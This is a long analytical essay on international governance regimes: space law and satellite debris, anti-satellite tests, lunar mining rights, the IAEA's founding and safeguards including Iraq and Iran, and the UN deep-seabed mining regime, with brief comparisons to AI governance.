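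A million satellites would be nearly sixty times the number operating today. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX had launched only half by 2038, it would have to launch the other 500,000 in two years, or almost 700 a day. The whole world launched little more than 4,000 in 2025. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that the licence does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all. SpaceX may end up launching far fewer than a million.

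Other large requests are still undecided. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC deferred part of the Starmind application. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies that plan data centres in orbit. Five are American and need FCC approval, which only SpaceX has so far. In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies.

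Close approaches have become more common as the number of satellites has grown. ESA (2025) found that the number of events that trigger avoidance procedures in low orbit rises every year. SpaceX told the FCC that Starlinks made about 25,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2023 and about 144,000 in the six months to May 2025. Over those two years the company also began to move its satellites at much lower estimated risks of collision, so the sixfold rise in manoeuvres overstates the rise in danger. Most of these manoeuvres are automatic, which works well as long as the other satellite stays on its predicted path. If both satellites can steer, their operators need to agree which one will move.

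### What radio regulators can and cannot do

The ITU's rules are binding and much more precise than Article IX. A government files the frequencies and orbits its operator wants, and the ITU publishes them. Later applicants generally have to coordinate with earlier ones, using technical data in a set format. To discourage hoarding, the ITU requires an operator to start using its frequencies within seven years. An operator with a large constellation must then deploy 10% of it within two years after that deadline, half within five years and all within seven. Starmind's deadlines follow the same timetable.

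These rules work because interference hurts both operators at once, and because an operator without recognised frequencies has trouble selling its service. Debris doesn't put the same pressure on operators, because a satellite that fails in a crowded orbit costs its owner nothing further and may not hit anything for fifty years.

National regulators therefore attach debris rules to the radio licence. In 2022 the FCC adopted a rule requiring satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their work. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that four of the six altitude bands proposed for Starmind lie above 600 kilometres, and that SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for those four before using them. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed from service.

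But the FCC is a radio regulator. Smith reports that it ruled any effects of Starmind on the environment or astronomy outside its jurisdiction, although the American Astronomical Society had asked it to consider them because no other licensing agency could. One country's regulator made this decision about orbits that every country uses, and other governments could comment but not vote.

### Four anti-satellite tests compared

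Since 2007 four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile fired from the ground or a ship.

| Test | Satellite | Altitude | Catalogued fragments | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | about 860 km | about 3,500 | Most are still there, some for a century or more |
| United States, February 2008 | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | about 250 km | about 175 | The last fell in 2009 |
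| India, March 2019 | Microsat-R, launched as a target | about 280 km | about 130 | The last fell in 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet spy satellite | about 480 km | about 1,800 | Most fell within a few years |

Altitude explains most of the difference. The American and Indian targets were so low that air resistance soon cleared most of the fragments. The Indian government had predicted that the debris would be gone in 45 days, but the last piece took more than three years to come down because the impact threw some fragments into much higher orbits. The Russian test was only about 60 kilometres above the International Space Station, whose crew of seven, including two Russians, sheltered in their return capsules.

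Most of the debris still in orbit from anti-satellite tests comes from the Chinese test that destroyed the Fengyun-1C satellite. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 2,650 pieces still in orbit from all such tests, only seven of them in the lower part of low Earth orbit. It lists another 760 from accidental collisions, largely from the American and Russian satellites that hit each other in 2009.

None of these tests broke a specific ban. China has the weakest defence under Article IX, because it gave no warning before filling a busy band of orbits with fragments. The American government announced its plan about a week ahead and said it wanted to destroy a tank of toxic fuel before the satellite carrying it fell to Earth. Critics suspected it also wanted to show what its missile defences could do. No government brought a formal claim under the treaty over any of the four tests.

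### A pledge, a veto and a working group

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from Earth. About three dozen countries have made the same pledge, though most of them have no such missiles. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained, so of the four countries that had destroyed satellites this way since 2007, only the United States supported it.

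The pledge still allows a country to build these missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and attack satellites with lasers, jamming or other satellites. Russia and China objected that the United States was asking others to stop after finishing its own tests. Since 2008 they have promoted a treaty that would ban placing any weapon in space. Each side's proposal mainly restricts what the other side is thought to want. American governments have rejected the treaty because nobody could verify it and because it would not restrict ground-based missiles, including the type that China used in 2007.

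In 2024, after the American warning about a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon, the Security Council took up the treaty's clearest rule, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming the duty not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit and calling on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. On 24 April, 13 of the 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Russian ambassador called the resolution a stunt, because the treaty already contained the ban, and wanted a ban on all weapons in space. In May, a Russian draft along those lines received seven of the nine votes it needed.

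The veto did not change the law, and Russia still says it supports Article IV. But the objection that the resolution was redundant doesn't explain a vote against it, especially since the American text also covered development, which the treaty does not.

UN talks on weapons in space have been slow. A working group on responsible behaviour ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly later merged the competing American-backed and Russian-backed processes into one group, which began work in 2025 after a dispute over procedure. The group works by consensus, and at the end of 2026 it was about halfway through a mandate that runs to 2028.

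### Why governments write guidelines instead of amendments

The treaty is easier to amend than the Antarctic rules. Under Article XV any party can propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties (60 of 118) accept it. However, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a strict limit on debris adopted by 60 countries would not apply to the United States, China or Russia unless they agreed. No amendment has ever been adopted. Many diplomats also fear that a conference to add a debris rule would let others reopen the rules on weapons or territory.

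Technical guidelines have developed in place of treaty amendments. Space agencies formed a debris committee in 1993, and in 2002 it published guidelines that include a 25-year limit on how long a dead object should remain in low orbit. A UN committee adopted a shorter set in 2007, and in 2019 it agreed on 21 guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. None of these guidelines is binding, so engineers can revise them without parliamentary ratification. They become binding when a regulator writes them into a licence or a space agency writes them into its contracts. ESA, for example, cut the 25-year limit to five years for its own projects in 2023.

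The weakness of this method was clear at once. The UN guidelines of 2007 advise against deliberately destroying satellites if the debris would last a long time. China helped draft them but destroyed Fengyun-1C while the committee was still considering them.

Compliance is better than that episode suggests. ESA found that 86% to 99% of satellites under a tonne that ended their missions in low orbit since 2020, depending on their size, were in orbits that decay within 25 years anyway, so their operators met the guideline mostly by flying low. Among heavier satellites, which make the most debris if something hits them, only 57% were on course to come down in time. Rocket stages are a clearer success, because operators have to use fuel to bring them down safely. The share they steered back into the atmosphere rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. ESA still considers compliance too low to keep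 low orbit usable in the long run, and thinks the rate of successful disposal has to reach nearly 100%.

### Who owns what a company mines

Article II rules out national claims to the Moon but leaves open whether someone can own ice mined there. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places where they extract them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

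Supporters compare mining with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. They also point to the rocks that American astronauts and Soviet probes brought back from the Moon. Both governments treated these as their property, and hardly anyone objected. In 1993 a few grains of the Soviet samples sold at auction in New York.

Opponents reply that ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself by breeding, so a company that removes all the ice from a lunar crater has taken what made the place valuable, whether or not it claims the ground. They also argue that a government can't grant property rights in something it has no authority over. Scientific samples are a weak precedent for an industry, since taking a few hundred kilograms of rock for laboratories didn't reduce anyone else's opportunities. Only the little-used Moon Agreement deals with mining directly, and it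 leaves the rules to a future international regime.

Article II does not settle this, and the American reading has gained support through state practice. In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. More than sixty countries have now joined, including India but not China or Russia. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". NASA also agreed in 2020 to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, in one case for a dollar, mainly to establish that such sales are lawful.

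The Accords are also meant to make Article IX more useful. A country working on the Moon would announce a "safety zone" around its site, give the reasons for its size, and expect others to coordinate before entering. The zone is meant to be temporary, and the signatories promise to respect free access. Suppose an American lander is extracting ice near the lunar south pole, and a Chinese rover wants to cross the zone to avoid much rougher ground. Under the Accords the two operators should talk, but China has not signed them, and the treaty gives it a right of free access to all areas of the Moon. The United States could rely only on the treaty's duty of due regard. If many such zones lasted for decades around the best sites, they would start to look like national territory.

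A UN working group has been drafting principles on space resources and is due to finish in 2027. It too needs consensus.

### Is the treaty failing?

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, argue that the treaty cannot cope with the pressure it is now under because it has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes for good. It therefore depends on the goodwill of its parties, which they think is running out. They compare it with the League of Nations. States increasingly make new agreements outside the treaty, and Barentine and Venkatesan expect that whoever reaches the best sites on the Moon first will keep others away. They want the law to recognise space as an environment, and governments to make licences conditional on environmental effects. The FCC's decision on Starmind, seven months after their article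 appeared, illustrates the gap they describe.

Their argument is less convincing on nuclear weapons. They suggest that major powers may already have put some in orbit, but admit that this is "speculative at best". Their historical example, the American Starfish Prime explosion of 1962, came before the treaty. In nearly sixty years no state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in space, and none has claimed any part of the Moon. The nearest thing to a challenge came in 1976, when eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them as their territory. Other governments rejected the claim, and it never took effect.

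Barentine and Venkatesan themselves call the treaty "our best option to date", so the disagreement is partly about what to expect of it. The bans on claiming territory and on placing nuclear weapons in orbit have held. Both are definite, and breaking either would be conspicuous. The request in Article IX that states be considerate has done almost nothing to limit debris.

It is harder to know how much credit the bans deserve, because states had other reasons to comply. American analysts judged in 1963 that an orbital bomb would be an expensive and inaccurate way to attack a city, and nobody has yet been able to make money from lunar land. Large constellations have weakened the first reason. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable hundreds of satellites, and Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink throughout its war with Russia. An orbital bomb makes more sense against a network of 11,000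 satellites than it did against a city, although it would also wreck the satellites of Russia's friends, and probably Russia's own.

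## The International Atomic Energy Agency: nuclear assistance in return for inspection

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but provides no way to check compliance. By contrast, the first American plan for controlling nuclear energy would have put an international authority in charge of the dangerous parts of the industry. A group of officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed it in March 1946. The authority would own and run every uranium mine and every plant that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It would also license and inspect national power stations and supply their fuel.

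The group chose ownership because bombs and power stations need much of the same equipment. An inspector who found a national uranium enrichment plant would have to guess what the government meant to do with it. If only the authority could lawfully own such a plant, finding one owned by a government would prove a violation.

Zaidi and Dafoe, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, give three reasons why people took such a radical scheme seriously. Many expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, the last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and the scientists who had built the bomb supported the idea.

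Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and forgo a bomb of its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the view that Soviet leaders rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first. In December 1946 the UN's commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets.

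### What Eisenhower offered instead

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, and American secrecy had failed to prevent this. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly asked for much less than Baruch had. His proposed agency would own only the uranium and fissile material that governments chose to give it. It would store this material safely and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower said the plan had the advantage that work could begin without a worldwide system of inspection.

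He also saw a military benefit. The United States had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so equal donations would weaken the Soviet weapons programme more.

In an April 1954 note, Soviet diplomats pointed out that the peaceful use of atomic energy could itself increase the production of weapons, because a power reactor makes plutonium as it runs. They would not discuss an agency until all states promised not to use nuclear weapons. The Americans refused and began work with their allies, and in 1955 the Soviet government decided to take part.

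### Negotiating the Statute

Eight governments drafted the first text: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Most of them mined uranium or controlled colonies that did, and they therefore expected to supply the agency. Four more governments joined them in 1956, including India and Brazil, which expected to ask the agency for help.

India's chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that safeguards would apply only to countries poor enough to need assistance, and not to the nuclear powers supplying it. He also argued that a technically advanced state could accept inspection of agency-assisted projects, learn from them, and use the knowledge in a parallel programme that was not inspected. The Soviet delegation supported India and warned against infringing national sovereignty.

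The hardest dispute was over plutonium. The draft let the agency require states to hand over the plutonium their reactors produced. Bhabha wanted India to keep its own because he planned to use it as fuel in later reactors. The compromise lets a state keep what it needs for peaceful work, under continued safeguards, and the agency may ask it to deposit only the excess.

Seats on the Board of Governors, which approves projects and judges breaches, raised the same conflict between suppliers and recipients. The negotiators settled on 23 seats:

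| Seats | Who filled them |
|---|---|
| 5 | The states most advanced in nuclear technology: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada |
| 5 | The most advanced state in each region that those five did not cover |
| 2 | Two of four smaller uranium producers: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance |
| 10 | States elected by the General Conference of all members |

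The regional rule effectively guaranteed India a seat, and did the same for South Africa until 1977, when the Board chose Egypt instead. The Board now has 35 members, and Wasil and colleagues count 13 seats reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so no government can block them alone, unlike in Antarctica, where any Consultative Party can block a decision.

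### The bargain, step by step

One of the first requests came from Japan, which in 1958 wanted natural uranium for a research reactor. Canada gave the agency three tonnes, and the agency sold it to Japan. Under the Statute, an arrangement of this kind goes through five steps:

1. The government describes its project, and the Board considers whether it is sound and safe.
2. The government promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards on what it receives. These also cover any plutonium it makes from the supplied uranium.
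3. The agency examines the design of the plant. The operator keeps records of its material, and the government sends regular reports.
4. Inspectors visit and compare the records with what they find.
5. If they find a breach, the Director General tells the Board. The Board calls on the government to put things right and reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop the help, ask for the material back and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights.

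Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. When the Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had already bombed, Russia and China opposed the referral and the Council took no action.

The bargain had a larger gap. Inspection was the price of assistance, so a country that asked the agency for nothing owed it nothing.

### A nearly empty bank

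Few countries asked the agency for assistance. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it was delivered. A government that wanted a reactor could get one sooner from the United States, which would also pay part of the cost. By the end of the 1950s, the United States had about forty bilateral agreements of this kind. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, counts more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000.

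American agreements usually gave the United States its own right to inspect. Other suppliers were less careful. Canada provided India with the CIRUS research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use it peacefully, but neither supplier secured international inspection. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion came from that reactor.

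In 2019, more than sixty years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency filled an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan with low-enriched uranium for states whose normal supply fails for political reasons.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The Statute gave the agency the right to inspect but did not specify how. India and the Soviet bloc resisted detailed rules, and the Board did not adopt any until January 1961. These rules covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which left out commercial power stations. The Soviet Union began to support detailed rules in about 1963, partly because it feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. The Board then extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and, by 1968, to plants that make fuel or extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing).

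The safeguards still applied only to particular plants and shipments, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another next door that no inspector could enter.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed that gap for the states that joined it. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept "full-scope safeguards", which cover all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. *The Nuclear Analogy* reports an argument that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

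The treaty made Bhabha's complaint about inequality more serious, and India never joined. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets while American and British firms were exempt from inspection. The United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to inspectors too. The model agreement of 1971 also limited routine inspections to agreed points in plants that the state had declared.

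Inspectors use a kind of bookkeeping. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the amount of material unaccounted for would be zero. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks. Accounting is much more reliable at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel rods.

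Suppliers also tightened their terms. In 1978 the United States made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries founded after India's nuclear test, did the same in 1992.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never entered. The inspectors had checked the declared material correctly, but Iraq had built the kind of parallel programme that Bhabha described in 1956.

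American intelligence had missed Iraq's weapons programme too. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that the CIA found no identifiable programme in 1983, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a power reactor. Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the war stopped the programme.

The agency did better in North Korea in 1992, when its analysis of samples showed that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. The next year, North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites.

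In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or decline. States that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit places outside declared plants, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

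Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency's conflicting goals sometimes slow its adoption of new tools, because it is unclear whether promoting nuclear power, preventing diversion or improving safety takes priority. The conflict dates from the original bargain, in which states accepted inspection in return for assistance.

### Did the assistance spread the bomb?

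Fuhrmann's statistical analysis finds that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the case studies in his later book include American assistance to Iran between 1957 and 1979 and Soviet assistance to Libya.

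Those studies concern help from one government to another. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the agency's own technical assistance, which earlier research had ignored. They found that states receiving its help with the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, which the agency exists partly to prevent.

The causation behind this correlation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek nuclear agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published replies to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). In his own research, Kroenig blames a narrower set of transfers: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing from the case of Yugoslavia that civil cooperation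 may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons, partly by making it easier for the country's scientists to leave.

Miller instead asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He compared the years from 1954 to 2000 in which countries had a power reactor with those in which they did not. The numbers of weapons programmes below are derived from his rates.

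| Country's situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Most of the difference in the second comparison disappears once Miller allows for wealth and industry. Countries with a reactor operating or under construction then have about 1.4 times other countries' odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that chance could easily explain. An industrial base multiplies the odds by about seven. Nuclear power had no statistically significant effect in any of his nine main models. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with a power programme got them, compared with three of the eight without.

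Miller suggests two reasons. A power programme attracts attention from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and it makes a country dependent on imported fuel and parts that sanctions could cut off. A government that wants a bomb may do better to build a small secret plant and no power stations, as Israel and North Korea did.

Miller acknowledges that the data are thin. The comparison covers only 15 weapons programmes, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller also leaves out research reactors, and India's plutonium came from one. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never began building a power station. The two findings are therefore compatible. Power stations under safeguards seem to have done little to spread weapons, but supplying research reactors, training and above all reprocessing technology is harder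 to defend.

None of these studies fully settles whether the agency's bargain was a good one, because they mostly compare countries that had assistance or reactors with countries that did not. In 1957 the United States and others were already supplying the technology, so the realistic alternative to assistance with inspection was often assistance with less inspection or no inspection.

### Iran without inspectors

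Iran applied the Additional Protocol under the nuclear deal it made with six powers in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States also bombed nuclear sites later that month.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites in Iran. In June 2026, after a second war and a 14-point memorandum to end it, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

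The agency's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from the 90% that weapons designers prefer. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, which is consistent with Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see the plant for the first time on the day the bombing began.

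Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked for guarantees that the agency's information would stay confidential. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At the end of November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again rejected the agency's inspection demands and called for condemnation of the strikes, ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports.

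Grossi has the better legal case, because a safeguards agreement remains in force after an attack on the sites it covers. But Iran's fear is reasonable, since an attacker could use a list of where its uranium is now to choose targets. Safeguards are based on the assumption that a government is safer showing inspectors its material than hiding it, and two wars have given Iran reason to doubt that.

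### How early the agency was

Governments set up the IAEA early but gave it most of its powers much later. The agency operated for more than three years without any inspection rules and for almost fourteen without a model agreement covering a whole country. Governments then tightened controls in response to things that had already gone wrong. India's nuclear test prompted the exporting countries to organise, and Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol.

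Founding the agency early still made those reforms easier. When governments wanted full-scope safeguards in 1968, they already had an organisation with trained inspectors and a Board that could act by majority vote. Proposals for a similar agency for AI often rely on being able to start small in the same way. In 1953 the hope was that countries would accept inspection in return for something they could not easily make themselves, but this worked only while suppliers acted together.

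Miller calls the fear that power stations would spread the bomb at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that believed it imposed controls that helped to prove it wrong. If so, the agency anticipated the spread of weapons and helped to limit it, along with American pressure and alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and according to AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation, only three of them acquired theirs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

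## The deep seabed: shared mining revenue, American refusal and the 1994 revision

The IAEA's founders expected it to distribute uranium, but hardly anyone asked for any. The governments that designed the seabed regime planned a bigger commercial role for their agency. It would keep half of every mining area a company surveyed, run its own mining company and collect a share of other companies' earnings.

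The idea came from Malta, which in August 1967 proposed a treaty making the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind. Its note, which the United Nations circulated as *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967), called for an agency to act "as a trustee for all countries" and for the net profits to go mainly to poor ones. On 1 November Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, explained the plan to a General Assembly committee.

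Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state controlled the nearby seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if it could exploit the resources there. National claims would therefore extend automatically as technology improved. Pardo predicted a scramble for the ocean floor, larger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, in which states would build missile bases as well as extract minerals.

Pardo took his estimates of the seabed's mineral wealth from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining engineer who had calculated how much metal lay in the potato-shaped nodules on the Pacific floor. The figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), the official record of Pardo's speech.

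| Metal | In Pacific nodules (billion tons) | Years of supply at 1960 consumption | Years of supply on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 | 150,000 | 100 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 | 200,000 | 40 |
| Copper | 7.9 | 6,000 | 40 |

Mero thought that companies could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. But his tonnages covered everything on the seabed, whether or not it could be mined at a profit, and the estimates he started from differed by a factor of almost nineteen. Large-scale mining would also have flooded its own market. Mero calculated that an operation meeting all American demand for nickel would produce twice as much cobalt and three times as much manganese as the country used. Pardo saw part of this problem, and warned that unrestricted mining would hold down the prices that mineral-exporting countries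 received.

An American congressman had asked "why the rush?" and argued that new legal barriers would deter investment "even before capabilities and resources are developed". Pardo answered that commercial exploitation was imminent, pointing to a submersible under construction that was meant to collect nodules from depths of up to 4,000 metres.

### The 1970 declaration

In 1969 the General Assembly called for a moratorium on seabed mining until states had agreed on a regime. Industrial states objected that such resolutions did not bind them, and that the freedom of the seas applied in the meantime. In December 1970 the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the common heritage of mankind. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (White, 1982) points out that the declaration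 left open where national jurisdiction ended, what kind of body would run the seabed beyond it, and how poor countries would receive special treatment. Governments with very different plans could therefore vote for it.

The American government was initially quite generous. In 1970 it proposed an international agency that would regulate mining beyond a depth of 200 metres and use the net revenue to help developing members. The magazine Resources called this "the first real attempt to give character and substance" to the common heritage. President Nixon's officials were also motivated by the needs of the navy, which wanted to stop coastal states from extending their seabed claims because these might grow to cover the water that its ships and submarines used.

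Coastal states largely won on that point. During the 1970s governments came to accept economic zones extending 200 nautical miles from the coast, which took in most of the known offshore oil and fish. This left little more than the nodules as common heritage. Pardo had warned that a seabed authority without significant resources would be meaningless.

### What each side wanted

Industrial states worried about their supply of metals. The United States imported nearly all its manganese and cobalt, much of the cobalt from Zaire. *Common Heritage or Commonwealth*, Storr's history of Australian resource diplomacy, says the oil crises that culminated in 1973 raised fears of conflict over resources and of running out of them.

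Companies also seemed almost ready to start. In 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, notified the Secretary of State that it claimed exclusive rights to a mine site in the Pacific. The same year the CIA sent Howard Hughes's ship *Glomar Explorer* to the Pacific to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story, that the ship was mining nodules, made the industry look more advanced than it was. In 1978 genuine test ships lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from depths of four to five kilometres.

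Developing countries, which negotiated together as the Group of 77, wanted a share of the revenue, access to the technology and a real say in running the industry, but they disagreed about how to get them. In 1971 Tanzania proposed an authority with strict control over all mining, while a group of thirteen states wanted the authority to do the mining itself. Britain proposed a much weaker body that would guarantee every state access and divide the proceeds.

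Countries that mined the same metals on land wanted protection from the new competition. White describes studies which predicted that by 1985 the seabed might supply half the world's cobalt and cut the price by two-thirds. It might also supply 73% of the manganese that developed countries imported and halve its price. Zaire, Zambia and Gabon had reason to worry, and so did Canada, a rich country with a large nickel industry, which pressed hard for limits on production. Storr finds that Australia supported the common heritage only where it helped secure Australia's own rights to resources.

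These demands conflicted because more mining would bring in more revenue to share but would also do more damage to mineral exporters, including some of the poorest countries.

The main negotiations, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, began in December 1973. In 1976 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, offered a compromise under which private companies would mine alongside an international company, the Enterprise. The United States would help the Enterprise obtain money and technology, and governments would later review the arrangement. The compromise became the basis of Part XI of the 1982 Convention.

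### One applicant under Part XI

A Japanese company that wanted to mine nodules between Hawaii and Mexico under the 1982 terms would first have needed a sponsoring state, presumably Japan, to supervise it. The company would have paid the International Seabed Authority $500,000 and handed over survey data for an area large enough for two mines, divided into halves of equal estimated value.

The Authority would then have had 45 days to choose one half and reserve it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company would have kept the other half, and since it could not know in advance which half that would be, it would have had no reason to make one worse. The Authority would also have gained its site without paying for a survey.

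Next, a technical commission would have examined the company's plan. If the commission recommended approval, the Authority's 36-state Council could have rejected the plan only by consensus, not counting Japan. The contract would have cost $1 million a year until mining began.

The company would also have had to offer its mining technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy anything equally good on the open market. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved site would have had a similar right. The duty would have ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The company could not have used an outside supplier's technology unless the supplier made the same promise.

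The company would have needed a production authorisation before mining commercially. Part XI capped the total nickel that seabed mines could produce each year. Each year's cap equalled the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60% of the growth since then.

Suppose demand for nickel had started at 800,000 tonnes and grown by 3% a year. It would have grown by about 127,000 tonnes over the five years, and 60% of the next year's growth would have added 17,000. All the mines together could then have produced 144,000 tonnes in the first year. Part XI reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and allowed no single mine more than 46,500, which would have left room for two full-sized private mines. The limit on nickel also limited the other metals, because they come from the same nodules.

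Once it was producing, the company could have chosen between two ways of paying the Authority:

- a royalty of 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or
- a smaller royalty, initially 2%, plus a share of its mining profits. This share started at 35% and could reach 70% in the later years of a very profitable mine.

In an early year with sales of $260 million and no profit, the royalty alone would have cost $13 million, and the mixed system $5.2 million.

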